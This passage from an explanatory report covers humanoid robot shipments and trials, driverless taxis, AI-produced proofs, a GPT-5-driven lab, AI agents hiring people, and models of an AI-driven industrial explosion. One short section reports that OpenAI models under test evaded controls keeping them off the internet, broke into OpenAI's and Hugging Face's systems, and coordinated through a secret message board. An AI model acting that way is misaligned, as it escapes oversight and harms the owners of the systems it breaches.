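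Different definitions probably explain part of this, since some machines with two arms and wheels count as humanoids only under a broad definition. But the firms also disagree about individual makers. Smart Analytics Global puts shipments by AgiBot, the largest maker, at 8,400 in the first half of 2026, while Counterpoint puts them at 9,700. Even figures credited to the same firm can differ. TechNode reports Omdia's 2025 figure for the Chinese company Unitree as 4,200 humanoids, but Fortune (2026), also citing Omdia, reports over 5,000.

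All the estimates show shipments growing very fast and Chinese companies making nearly all the robots. Fortune reports that Figure and Tesla each shipped a few hundred humanoids or fewer in 2025. Counterpoint counted more than 38,000 humanoid shipments in the first nine months of 2026, including over 16,000 in the third quarter (IT Home's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台* (2026)). That is still far fewer than the 655,000 conventional industrial robots the IFR expects factories to install in 2026.

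### How many of them do useful work?

Counterpoint also estimates what buyers use humanoids for. Each number of robots in the table is Counterpoint's share for that use in the first half of 2026 multiplied by a total of 22,000.

| Use | Share of shipments | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Entertainment, performance, research and data production | about 63% | 13,900 |
| Service and guidance, such as reception work | 19% | 4,200 |
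| Manufacturing | 13% | 2,900 |
| Warehousing and logistics | 5% | 1,100 |

About 4,000 humanoids therefore went to factories and warehouses. Counterpoint's Ethan Qi said in December that such deployments were still at the proof-of-concept stage, so many of the robots were probably being tested. It's likely that far fewer than 4,000 did work that a customer would otherwise have paid a person to do, though nobody seems to have counted.

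The service category includes some regular work. IT Home reports that a pharmacy project by the robot maker Galbot and the delivery company Meituan has moved from a pilot to daily operation. AgiBot expects to have about 1,000 robots in one company's theme parks by the end of the year, mostly as guides. Robots are also rented to dance at trade fairs, but their routines can be as fixed as a welding robot's.

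TechNode's *Chinese makers accounted for more than 97% of global humanoid robot shipments* (2026) appears to contradict this picture, reporting that industrial and commercial uses made up more than 70% of shipments in the same six months. The figures may differ because "commercial" could include robots hired out for shows, which Counterpoint counts as entertainment. IDC's figures for 2025 are closer to Counterpoint's, with over 85% of humanoids used for performances, education, data collection and guided tours.

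Counterpoint's forecasts also warrant some caution. The company earlier predicted that logistics, manufacturing and the car industry would account for 72% of humanoid installations in 2027. Factories and warehouses accounted for 18% in the first half of 2026, so their share would have to quadruple to match that forecast.

### Sheet metal at BMW

The best-known factory trial of a humanoid took place at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. Two Figure 02 robots, made by Figure, took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed them on a fixture for a conventional robot to weld. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that the humanoids ran for 1,250 hours over 11 months and loaded more than 90,000 parts. BMW Group says this supported production of more than 30,000 cars, which works out at about three parts per car.

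The two companies that ran the trial reported these totals, which imply a pace of 72 parts an hour. The robots reportedly worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. One robot on that schedule for 11 months would have run for about 2,400 hours, nearly twice the total for both robots, so the robots can't have kept to that schedule for the whole trial.

Figure set targets for speed, accuracy (more than 99% of parts placed correctly) and human interventions (none during a shift). Its account of the trial gave these targets but not the actual number of interventions, which would be the best measure of how independently the robots worked.

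One of the two targets is also much stricter than the other. A robot placing 72 parts an hour makes 720 placements in a ten-hour shift, so 99% accuracy would mean about seven errors per shift. Even at 99.9%, only about half of all shifts would be free of errors. To meet both targets, a robot would have to be far more accurate than 99% or correct nearly all its mistakes itself.

BMW was satisfied enough to continue. TimesLIVE's *BMW expands use of humanoid robots at US production plants* (2026) describes a new job for the next model, Figure 03, which will pick unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order assembly workers need them. This job involves more variation than loading a fixture, so it will be a harder test, but still easier than working in the unfamiliar homes where Figure's Helix 2.5 robots failed at 44% of their chores.

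### What a success rate means over a working day

The British company Humanoid has tested a wheeled robot with two arms at Siemens's electronics factory in Erlangen, Germany. The robot lifted containers off a stack and put them on a conveyor for workers to collect. According to Humanoid and Siemens, it moved 60 containers an hour, ran for more than eight hours and succeeded more than 90% of the time. No outside organisation measured these results.

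A robot that succeeds "more than 90%" of the time could be very useful or much less so, depending on the exact rate. The table shows how often a robot making 60 moves an hour would fail, and how often it would complete a ten-step task if each step had the same independent chance of success.

| Success per move | Failures per hour | Average time between failures | Ten-step tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
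| 90% | 6 | 10 minutes | 35% |
| 99% | 0.6 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.06 | 17 hours | 99% |
| 99.99% | 0.006 | 1 week | 99.9% |

Suppose a robot attempts 60 tasks an hour and a worker needs two minutes to deal with each failure. At a 90% success rate, the robot takes up 12 minutes of the worker's time every hour, so the worker can look after at most five robots. At 99%, the limit is 50. Both limits would be lower in practice, because some failures happen at the same time and the worker has to walk between robots. A robot that notices its mistake and tries again needs less help, so interventions per hour are a more informative measure than the success rate alone.

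High reliability also takes a long time to demonstrate. If a robot fails with probability p on each move, its chance of completing n moves without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below p, engineers need a run long enough that a robot with failure rate p would have had only a 5% chance of completing it:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 3/p

For a failure rate of one in 1,000, that is 3,000 moves in a row without a mistake, which would take the Erlangen robot 50 hours. In an eight-hour run, it makes only 480 moves. The containers, lighting and layout would also have to vary as much during the test as they do in normal work, or the result would hold only for the test conditions.

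### A thousand robots, if the trials succeed

The warehouse operator GXO is planning a much larger deployment. Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026) reports that GXO will test Apollo, a humanoid made by the American company Apptronik, in working warehouses from 2027. The tests will cover jobs such as picking goods, moving containers, packing and sorting. If the robots meet agreed targets for productivity, safety and operations, the companies intend to introduce up to 1,000 of them over four years, starting in North America in late 2027.

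The plan is good evidence that a large customer takes humanoids seriously, but not yet that they work. The first deployment will come about three years after GXO and Apptronik began working together in 2024. GXO will pay for the robots as a service, which leaves Apptronik with more of the financial risk if the robots prove unreliable. For comparison, the world's factories install 1,000 conventional robots about every 15 hours.

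### Taxis without drivers

Driverless taxis are the most developed example of AI-controlled machines operating among the public. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, said in February 2026 that it was providing more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas and hoped to reach a million a week by the end of the year. In China, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week in October 2025.

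Before Waymo opens a service in a city, it makes a detailed three-dimensional map of the streets, including lanes, kerbs and traffic lights. The car works out its position by comparing this map with readings from its cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. Many times a second, its software tracks nearby vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, predicts where each might go, and chooses a path. The system therefore uses an explicit representation of the state to predict and plan, as the robot in the cup example did. The map, like fixtures in a factory, leaves the machine less to work out as it operates. The car doesn't have to discover the layout of a junction while driving through it, but it still has to detect when roadworks have made the map wrong.

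Waymo's safety record is good. In 2025, its researchers published a study comparing 56.7 million miles driven by its cars, with no one at the wheel, to human driving. They adjusted the human crash rates to match the areas where Waymo operates. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused a suspected serious injury or worse, with a 95% confidence interval of 39% to 99%, which is wide because such crashes are rare. By September 2025, the cars had driven 127 million miles, and the company put the reduction at about 90%.

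Waymo's employees made the comparison, but outsiders can check many of the underlying data because American regulators require companies to report crashes of automated vehicles. Researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re also compared insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers. These results apply to the places and conditions in which Waymo chose to operate. Waymo began offering the public freeway rides only in November 2025, so the results contain little evidence about driving at high speed.

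Self-driving cars haven't yet driven enough miles to compare their death rate with that of human drivers. The United States had about 1.26 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2023. By the same formula as for the containers, a company's cars would need to drive about 240 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate was lower.

Waymo's cars still get help from people. In unclear situations, a car can send a question to a remote worker, who sees its camera images and suggests an answer. The worker doesn't steer, and the car's software can reject the advice. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 of these workers were on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. In the earlier example, one worker could cover far fewer robots with a 90% success rate.

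That ratio depends on few cars needing help at the same time. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars could treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked for confirmation first. So many asked at once that the answers were delayed, and stopped cars blocked some streets. A calculation that treats failures as independent leaves out the possibility that identical cars will all need help for the same reason.

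Cruise, a rival owned by General Motors, had a more serious failure. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, but its software misclassified the collision as a side impact and lost track of the person under the car. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 6 metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi work in December 2024.

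Waymo took about 16 years to reach hundreds of thousands of rides a week. It began as a Google project in 2009, gave a blind man a ride on public roads with nobody else in the car in 2015, and opened a driverless service to the general public in Phoenix in 2020.

Household and warehouse robots may not need as long as self-driving cars, because they can start with pretrained networks that didn't exist in 2009, and a dropped container does far less damage than a crash. But these robots have to touch things to do their job, while a car mostly has to avoid touching things and can control its movement with steering, accelerator and brakes. Stopping when unsure is also not always safe for a robot, for example when it is holding something heavy above a person's foot.

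## What can AI do without a body, and where does the lack of one hold it back?

Unlike a warehouse robot, an AI system that writes proofs or software doesn't have to handle physical objects. In 2026, such systems produced results that would matter even if nobody ever built a good robot.

### Proofs, software and an intrusion

In September, OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow could break down. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), an internal AI system proved that it can. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result massive but controversial.

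OpenAI also released a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge later found that the Lean version doesn't match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code still contains a correct solution, so the result probably stands.

In November, five physicists accepted an OpenAI model's proof of the first part of another Millennium problem. The problem concerns Yang–Mills theory, which describes three of the four fundamental forces. The Lean version of the proof has about a million lines of code, according to Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*. OpenAI chose the physicists, who checked that the code addressed the right problem but did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written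 proof. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, called the proof a "very important milestone" but doubts that it will change how physicists work. They already trusted the theory because its predictions match experiments extremely well.

AI systems have also caused harm without a body. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the intrusion mainly to an unreleased model running with reduced safeguards. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that the agents coordinated the attack through a secret message board, which two outside research organisations,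 METR and Redwood Research, analysed.

These results show that AI can do important things without a body, but they are little evidence of whether it can handle the physical world. Proving a theorem about fluids, for example, is very different from predicting how wine will pour from a particular bottle. Proofs and computer systems, like the ARC-AGI-3 games, consist of symbols that a model can read exactly, and a computer can often check the result.

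### How much work is physical?

A rough way to estimate the physical share of work is to count the jobs that people can't do from home. In *How Many Jobs Can be Done at Home?*, Dingel and Neiman (2020) did this for the United States, using survey data on what each occupation involves to decide whether people could do it entirely at home. An occupation that requires working outdoors every day, for example, does not qualify. They then combined these classifications with job counts from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

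Dingel and Neiman found that people could do 37% of jobs entirely at home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. On average, these jobs therefore paid about 45% more than the others. They regard 37% as an upper bound, according to Chicago Booth's *Does Hybrid Work, Work?*, so at least 63% of jobs, with 54% of the wages, require someone to be present for some of the work. The share of jobs that require presence is higher in poorer countries.

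The study measured only where people could work, so it doesn't show that 63% of all work is physical or that AI can do the other 37%. A nurse, for example, has to be at the hospital but spends part of each shift writing notes, which AI could do.

Many remote jobs also depend on physical work by others. An architect can draw a hospital at home, but the drawings are of little use unless builders put it up. Dingel and Neiman therefore caution, in CEPR's *How many jobs can be done at home?*, against treating the share of jobs that can be done at home as the share of output that would survive if everybody stayed at home. The same caution applies to AI, because even if AI did all the architects' work for free, the number of hospitals would still depend on the number of builders.

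### When only part of a project gets faster

The physical part of a project also limits how much time AI can save. Suppose desk work takes up a share d of the project's time, and AI makes that part s times faster. The whole project then runs faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − d) + d/s)

If desk work takes 60% of a project's time and AI does it ten times faster, the whole project runs 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2, times faster. Even if the desk work took no time, the project would run only 2.5 times faster. A mathematical proof is almost entirely desk work, so this limit hardly affects it.

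The formula assumes the physical work stays the same, but people can sometimes reorganise it. Suppose the project takes 100 days, including 40 days of tests in four 10-day rounds.

| Arrangement | Desk work | Tests | Total | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 60 days | 40 days | 100 days | 1 |
| Desk work ten times faster | 6 days | 40 days | 46 days | 2.2 |
| Same, with two rounds of tests instead of four | 6 days | 20 days | 26 days | 3.8 |
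| Same, with all four rounds at once | 6 days | 10 days | 16 days | 6.3 |

Better analysis might eliminate two of the four rounds of tests, for example if a simulation can rule out the bad designs. Running all four rounds at once takes four times the equipment, and it works only if engineers can plan each round without knowing the results of the others. Neither method shortens the individual tests, so a project that has to wait a month for concrete to harden can't take less than a month.

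### Novices with a language model

AI might also speed up the physical part by telling people what to do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Everyone had access to the internet, and a randomly chosen 77 could also use language models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each participant worked alone for up to eight weeks on five tasks, ranging from measuring small amounts of liquid to growing cells and producing a harmless virus.

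Only four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). Chance could easily produce a difference this small, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculate that if language models had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

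The results for individual tasks are a little more favourable to the models. Hong and colleagues combined them and estimate that a language model makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. The true effect could therefore be anything from a moderate reduction to more than a doubling. The apparent benefit was clearest in growing cells, where 69% of people with language models succeeded, compared with 55% of those without. People with language models also tended to get further through the steps of a task, even when they didn't finish it.

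Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that some laboratory skills are easier to learn by watching than by reading. Beginners may also fail to notice when a model is wrong. In one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials.

The trial ended in August 2025, and participants had access to GPT-5 only for the last two weeks. Newer models may well help more, and so might better training in using them. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a model with expert knowledge can turn a novice into an expert.

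### A laboratory run by GPT-5

Another approach is to let machines do the laboratory work. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory in Boston that belongs to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 had to find a cheaper way to make a protein from a mixture of DNA, chemicals and the contents of broken-open bacteria.

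GPT-5 chose the ingredients and amounts, and a program rejected any design the laboratory could not carry out. Machines then mixed the ingredients in plastic plates with 384 small wells, kept the plates warm and measured how much protein formed. GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. Over six months and six rounds, the laboratory tested nearly 30,000 mixtures on 480 plates. Only two plates had a basic design flaw, such as wells that contained nothing but sugars.

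The best mixture made the protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. The laboratory saved time by running tests in parallel, as in the last row of the project table. The last three rounds took two months, while incubating their 238 plates one after another would have taken about 200 days, since a plate usually needed 20 hours.

Ginkgo's staff still wrote all the instructions for the machines, prepared and loaded the chemicals, and changed solutions that the machines could not dispense accurately. After the third round, they also improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. The next round brought a large improvement, but by then GPT-5 also had internet access, data analysis software and a copy of the paper with the best published recipe, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from GPT-5. The $422 figure comes from tests people did by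 hand in small tubes, because mixtures produce much more protein in tubes than in the plates.

It's also unclear how well the recipes work for other proteins. When the researchers tried one of their best recipes on 12 other proteins, only six showed up clearly in a standard test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) acknowledges that the results cover one protein and one production system, and that the work needed human oversight.

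Like the Philips shaver factory described earlier, the laboratory limits the variation its machines have to handle, because every sample sits in a standard plate. This approach should work for other experiments that fit on a plate and give a measurable result within a day or so. It is much less suited to testing an engine or finding out whether a drug helps patients over five years.

### People as AI's hands

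An AI system can also pay people to do physical work. RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026, is supposed to let AI agents hire people for tasks. According to Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks*, an agent helping to run a convention paid someone to deliver beer when supplies ran low.

It is hard to tell how often AI agents hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, counted 303 public listings in February, 99 of them posted through channels meant for software. A person can use those channels too, and an AI agent can use the ordinary website, so 99 is not a reliable count of listings by AI. Semafor reports more than 11,000 job ads, but that figure may count places for workers rather than ads, because the 303 listings offered about 12,000 places. Few of the jobs may have led to any work, since 35 of the 37 listings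 marked as completed had no record of a worker filling a place.

By the end of May, there were more listings, and *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) found that 48.5% of the 779 tasks it examined required physical action. Only 72 of the tasks had a requester labelled as an agent or bot, and more than half of the 779 had already been cancelled. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) cautions that researchers need to study other sites over a longer period before generalising from these early figures.

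An agent that hires someone still has to find out whether the job was done. Without a camera at the scene, it has to rely on what the worker sends, and 37% of the tasks in YeckehZaare's sample asked for a photograph. The agent faces the same hidden-state problem as in the cup example, except that the worker may also lie.

An AI system that directs regular staff has more continuous access to human physical labour. In San Francisco, the start-up Andon Labs gave an AI agent called Luna $100,000 and the job of running a shop with two human employees (Observer, *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store*, 2026). Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude, chose the stock, designed the shop's interior and hired the staff. SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) reports that Luna failed to schedule anyone for the opening day, though it persuaded one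 employee to come in at the last minute. People signed the lease and helped with permits, and Andon Labs is the legal employer.

In August, Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. It had lost track of the attendance policy it had written and needed a reminder, according to *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026). Luna's worst mistakes therefore had little to do with lacking a body. It had people to unpack boxes and serve customers, but it did not reliably keep track of its own plans and rules.

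An AI system that can persuade its users to act may not need to pay or employ anyone. Millions of people already ask chatbots how to repair things or what to buy, and some then follow the advice. In a sense, the novices in the laboratory trial did physical work for a language model, though they chose the questions and could ignore the answers. Their results suggest that people persuaded to attempt a difficult physical task may still fail to complete it.

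AI can get almost any kind of physical work done by acting through people, including work that no robot can do. But this doesn't add workers. If an agent hires an electrician, that electrician is not available for another job, and the work takes about as long as before. AI could still raise output by organising people better, and the next section estimates how much this might add in factories.

### Chips, power and construction

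AI's growth also depends on physical work. The amount of work AI systems can do is roughly the number of chips multiplied by the work each chip does. Better software raises the work per chip, but additional chips have to be built. If software doubles the work per chip in a year while the number of chips grows by half, the total triples, whereas with no new chips it would only double.

Software progress also depends on hardware. Researchers usually have to run a new training method on chips to find out whether it works, and large tests can occupy thousands of chips for weeks. If an AI system generates ideas ten times faster, testing will soon limit its progress unless it also gets more chips or needs fewer tests. The formula for the 100-day project applies here too, with computer time in place of physical work.

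Making more chips takes factories, specialised machines and very pure materials. AI can help design a chip, but the factory typically needs about three months to make it, layer by layer. The chips then need a building, cooling and electricity. A data centre with 100,000 chips that each use 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, needs 150 megawatts, about as much as 125,000 American homes use on average. If the local grid can supply only 100 megawatts, a third of the chips will sit idle until somebody builds a power station or a new transmission line.

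AI can shorten some of this work by finding a better site, preparing permit applications or scheduling deliveries. It can also use chips more efficiently, or gain access to someone else's computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. But breaking into a computer doesn't add to the world's supply of computing power. To increase that supply, people still have to pour concrete, install transformers, connect cables and replace parts that fail.

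## How fast could production grow if AI could do physical work?

Robots that could pour concrete, install transformers and assemble machines could also build more robots, and the mines, power stations and factories needed to make them. The rapid growth that might follow is called an industrial explosion.

Production grows slowly today partly because companies can build machines but not workers. As 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* explains, doubling both workers and machines can roughly double output, but doubling the machines alone can't. If factories could also build robot workers, growth would compound. A stock of robots and machines that doubled every five years would grow fourfold in ten years, while one that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold.

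### From directed workers to autonomous factories

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe one version of the process in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note. It has three stages:

- **AI-directed human labour.** People still do the physical work, but AI systems watch through phone cameras and other sensors and advise each worker.
- **Autonomous factories.** Robots replace the workers. No single robot can copy itself, but the factories together can make all the machines they contain.
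- **Nanotechnology.** Extremely small machines build things, because small objects are generally faster to make than large ones.

Davidson and Hadshar expect this process to start later and run more slowly than rapid progress in AI software. It would start later because physical tasks are more varied than AI research, there is less data on how people do them, and software avoids many practical difficulties. It would run more slowly partly because robot technology perhaps takes one to four years to double, while AI chips double in computing power per dollar about every two years and algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Even with a perfect humanoid design, a company would also need years to build millions of robots, whereas it can run millions of copies of a trained AI model at once.

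One estimate is that AI-directed labour could raise physical output tenfold. Good advice might double the average worker's output, since the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better management might triple output, because top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. Moving office workers to manual jobs might double total physical output. Multiplying these gains gives a factor of 12, which the estimate rounds to 10.

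This estimate looks high. Dingel and Neiman estimate that at least 63% of American jobs require someone to be present, so moving everyone else into those jobs would increase that workforce by at most 59%. Top firms may also have better machines, which other firms can't get from advice. Making ten times as many cars would take roughly ten times as much steel, so steelworks and mines would have to expand too.

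### How soon would a robot pay for itself?

For autonomous factories, Davidson and Hadshar imagine robots that can do any manual job, including building more robots. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could do three times as much by working day and night, and twice as much again if AI controlled it as well as the most productive workers control their bodies. Its work would be worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to make, it would pay for itself in

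100,000 / 240,000 ≈ 0.42 years, or 5 months

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a similar estimate of under six months. It adds that outside investment could make the number of robots grow faster than the robots' own earnings would allow.

Davidson and Hadshar think five months is too short. The $100,000 includes only a small charge for the factory, because the manufacturer spreads that cost over perhaps ten years. If robots doubled every year, the manufacturer would have to recover the cost in one year, making the charge ten times as large. Building a factory now takes one to two years, and building one in weeks would cost much more.

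The size of the correction depends on how much of the robot's price pays for the factory. If f is that share and T is the doubling time in years, then

T = 0.42 × (1 − f + 10f/T)

With f at 20%, T is about 1.1 years. Even if the whole price were spent on the factory, T would be only about two years. Davidson and Hadshar first estimate one to two years, then lower this to about a year or less because AI would also do the design and management that people now do.

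This method values the robot's work at today's wages, but plentiful robots would push wages down. The payback time in dollars would then no longer show how fast robots could multiply.

Their other method, which they trust more, compares what factories cost with what they produce:

doubling time ≈ value of buildings and machines / value added per year

Davidson and Hadshar, citing the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, report that American manufacturing had $5.4 billion of physical capital and $2.6 billion of value added in 2022. Both figures must be in trillions, because *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a series of technical posts by Damon Binder, uses the same agency's data to put all private plant and equipment at about $27 trillion. Manufacturing can't own only a five-thousandth of that. The error doesn't affect the ratio of capital to value added, which gives a doubling time of about two years.

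Human labour makes up roughly half the cost of that production, and robots would have to replace it. But factories could run day and night under better management, so Davidson and Hadshar again estimate about a year or less. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years", so the estimate is imprecise. The most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years.

Davidson and Hadshar expect later doublings to be faster, because manufacturers usually find cheaper methods as they produce more. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. Suppose it takes three doublings, and the first takes a year. The first three then take three years, the next three 18 months, the next three nine months, and so on. Any number of doublings would fit within six years, so the pattern must eventually break. Davidson and Hadshar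 suggest that doubling times could eventually fall to days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, but animal reproduction is poor evidence about how fast people can build a steelworks.

### An economy with two industries

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses much more detailed data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do people's work at a competitive cost, but no other new technology. He combines the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, with data on the equipment and buildings each industry owns.

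The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the maximum growth rate of an economy that produces all its own inputs. Vienneau (2014), in *Even if workers could live on air*, points out that this rate is also the highest possible rate of profit, which owners would earn if wages were zero.

Suppose an economy has only two industries, steel and machines, and the machines include robots that do all the work. A machine in a steelworks makes 4 tonnes of steel a year. A machine in a machine factory makes 3 new machines a year, each from 4 tonnes of steel. Every year, 5% of all machines wear out. With 100 machines, growth depends on how many of them work in each industry:

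| Making steel | Making machines | New machines a year | Growth after wear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 (short of steel) | 45% |
| 75 | 25 | 75 | 70% |
| 90 | 10 | 30 (short of machine factories) | 25% |

With 75 machines making steel, both industries run at full capacity, and no other split of the machines gives faster growth. The von Neumann rate is therefore 70% a year. If new machines start work immediately, the stock doubles in about one year (ln 2 / 0.70).

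For the real economy, Binder looks for the growth rate g that satisfies

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

Here x lists the output of every industry. Ax is what the industries use up in production, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the additional equipment and buildings. In the example, the 75 new machines consist of 5 replacements and 70 additions. Because this is the fastest possible growth, nothing is left for consumers.

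Binder finds that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. Today, Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Building many more factories would be pointless without workers to run them.

### Delays and consumption

Construction delays slow this growth, because the machines that start work today were ordered when the economy was smaller. If a new machine takes L years to enter service, the growth rate in the two-industry example is the solution of

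g = 0.75e^(−gL) − 0.05

A six-month delay raises the doubling time from about 12 months to 16, and a two-year delay raises it to 25.

The table shows doubling times, in years, calculated from the growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Today's working hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance |
|---|---|---|
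| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Robots and chips have a cost | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Mining and energy cost more | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Construction takes time | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Consumers receive part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The row with construction delays is consistent with Binder's claim that the economy would still double in well under two years. He also writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. That figure seems to leave out the delays, because the last row, where growth is about half as fast as in the row above, gives a doubling time of 2.2 years or more.

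Production could grow faster with different methods. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, industries choose methods that suit cheap labour, including some that American factories used decades ago. An old steel mill needed more workers than a modern one but less machinery per tonne. This shortens the estimated doubling time to between four and eight months, though Binder warns that several of the adjustments are very uncertain.

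Production would also take longer than a year to double at first, because the economy would have to shift towards making machinery, which is 17% of output in the fastest-growing economy and 1% today. Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models growth from the existing American economy, on the condition that consumption doesn't fall. If half of output goes into investment and construction takes half a year, energy production would need 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 to double again. These estimates are optimistic in one respect, because the model assumes a planner who always invests in the right industries, and real investors make mistakes.

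### Would AI that can do every remote job be able to run a robot?

None of these calculations tests whether AI can do the physical work. Binder argues that an AI system able to do every remote job could also operate a robot. Some remote jobs, such as mechanical engineering and animation, require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control.

Taken literally, this claim is nearly true by definition, because teleoperating a robot is a remote job. But AI could do every ordinary office job and still lack a teleoperator's skill. For example, an animator decides how a cup moves, so a mistake can't cause a spill, as a teleoperator's could. Binder says current systems are not close to AGI, so the frontier models' failures on RoboWorld's test tasks don't refute him. But the failures suggest that AI may master remote work well before physical work.

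*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) illustrates how long AI could take to move from cognitive to physical work. In its example, a physical task needs ten million times as much computation as a cognitive one. With computation growing by 22% a year, AI can do the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task after 92. The ten-million figure is assumed rather than measured. If computation doubled every year instead, the gap between the two tasks would shrink from about 80 years to 23.

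Binder also claims that hardware is not the bottleneck. Operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with hooks that have two rigid fingers and give no sense of touch, though the wearer can feel the pull of the cable that works the hook. These examples are good evidence that simple hardware can do skilled work under human control, but weaker evidence that it can do so cheaply and for long enough.

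Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot doing $30-an-hour work 24 hours a day would pay for itself in six weeks. It would work 1,250 hours in 52 days, whereas the two Figure robots at BMW took 11 months to work that many hours between them. Binder also writes that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, however, a tenfold rise in costs lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's working hours. That would still be very fast, so robots' durability and skill seem to matter more than their price.

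### Tasks that only people can do

Even very capable robots might leave some tasks to people, and those tasks would limit production just as the tests limited the 100-day project. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) compares such tasks to the rubber O-rings that leaked and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* describes a hypothetical economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. Writing 100 times faster might only double the size of that economy, because opinion pieces can't replace buildings.

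Binder replies that workers freed from other tasks could do the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needed people, production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of workers. This depends on workers being able to switch. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily more of one thing makes up for less of another. In a standard model, if machines did a share s of all tasks in unlimited quantity and the other workers stayed where they were, output would rise by a factor of

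(1 − s)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that the economist Charles Jones uses 0.2 for σ. With s at 95%, output would then rise only 2.1-fold. Retraining could therefore determine whether output rises twofold or 20-fold. Most of the novices in the laboratory trial failed even with a language model's help, which is a reason not to expect retraining to be quick.

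### Copper, oil and chips

Mining is only about 1% of output, so Binder expects that minerals could become much more expensive without slowing growth much. Copper is one of the harder cases. Mined ore contained about 2% copper in 1900 and contains about 0.5% today. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, an economy ten times as large would have to use ore with about 0.15%, which takes roughly 3.3 times as much mining equipment per tonne of copper. But aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses.

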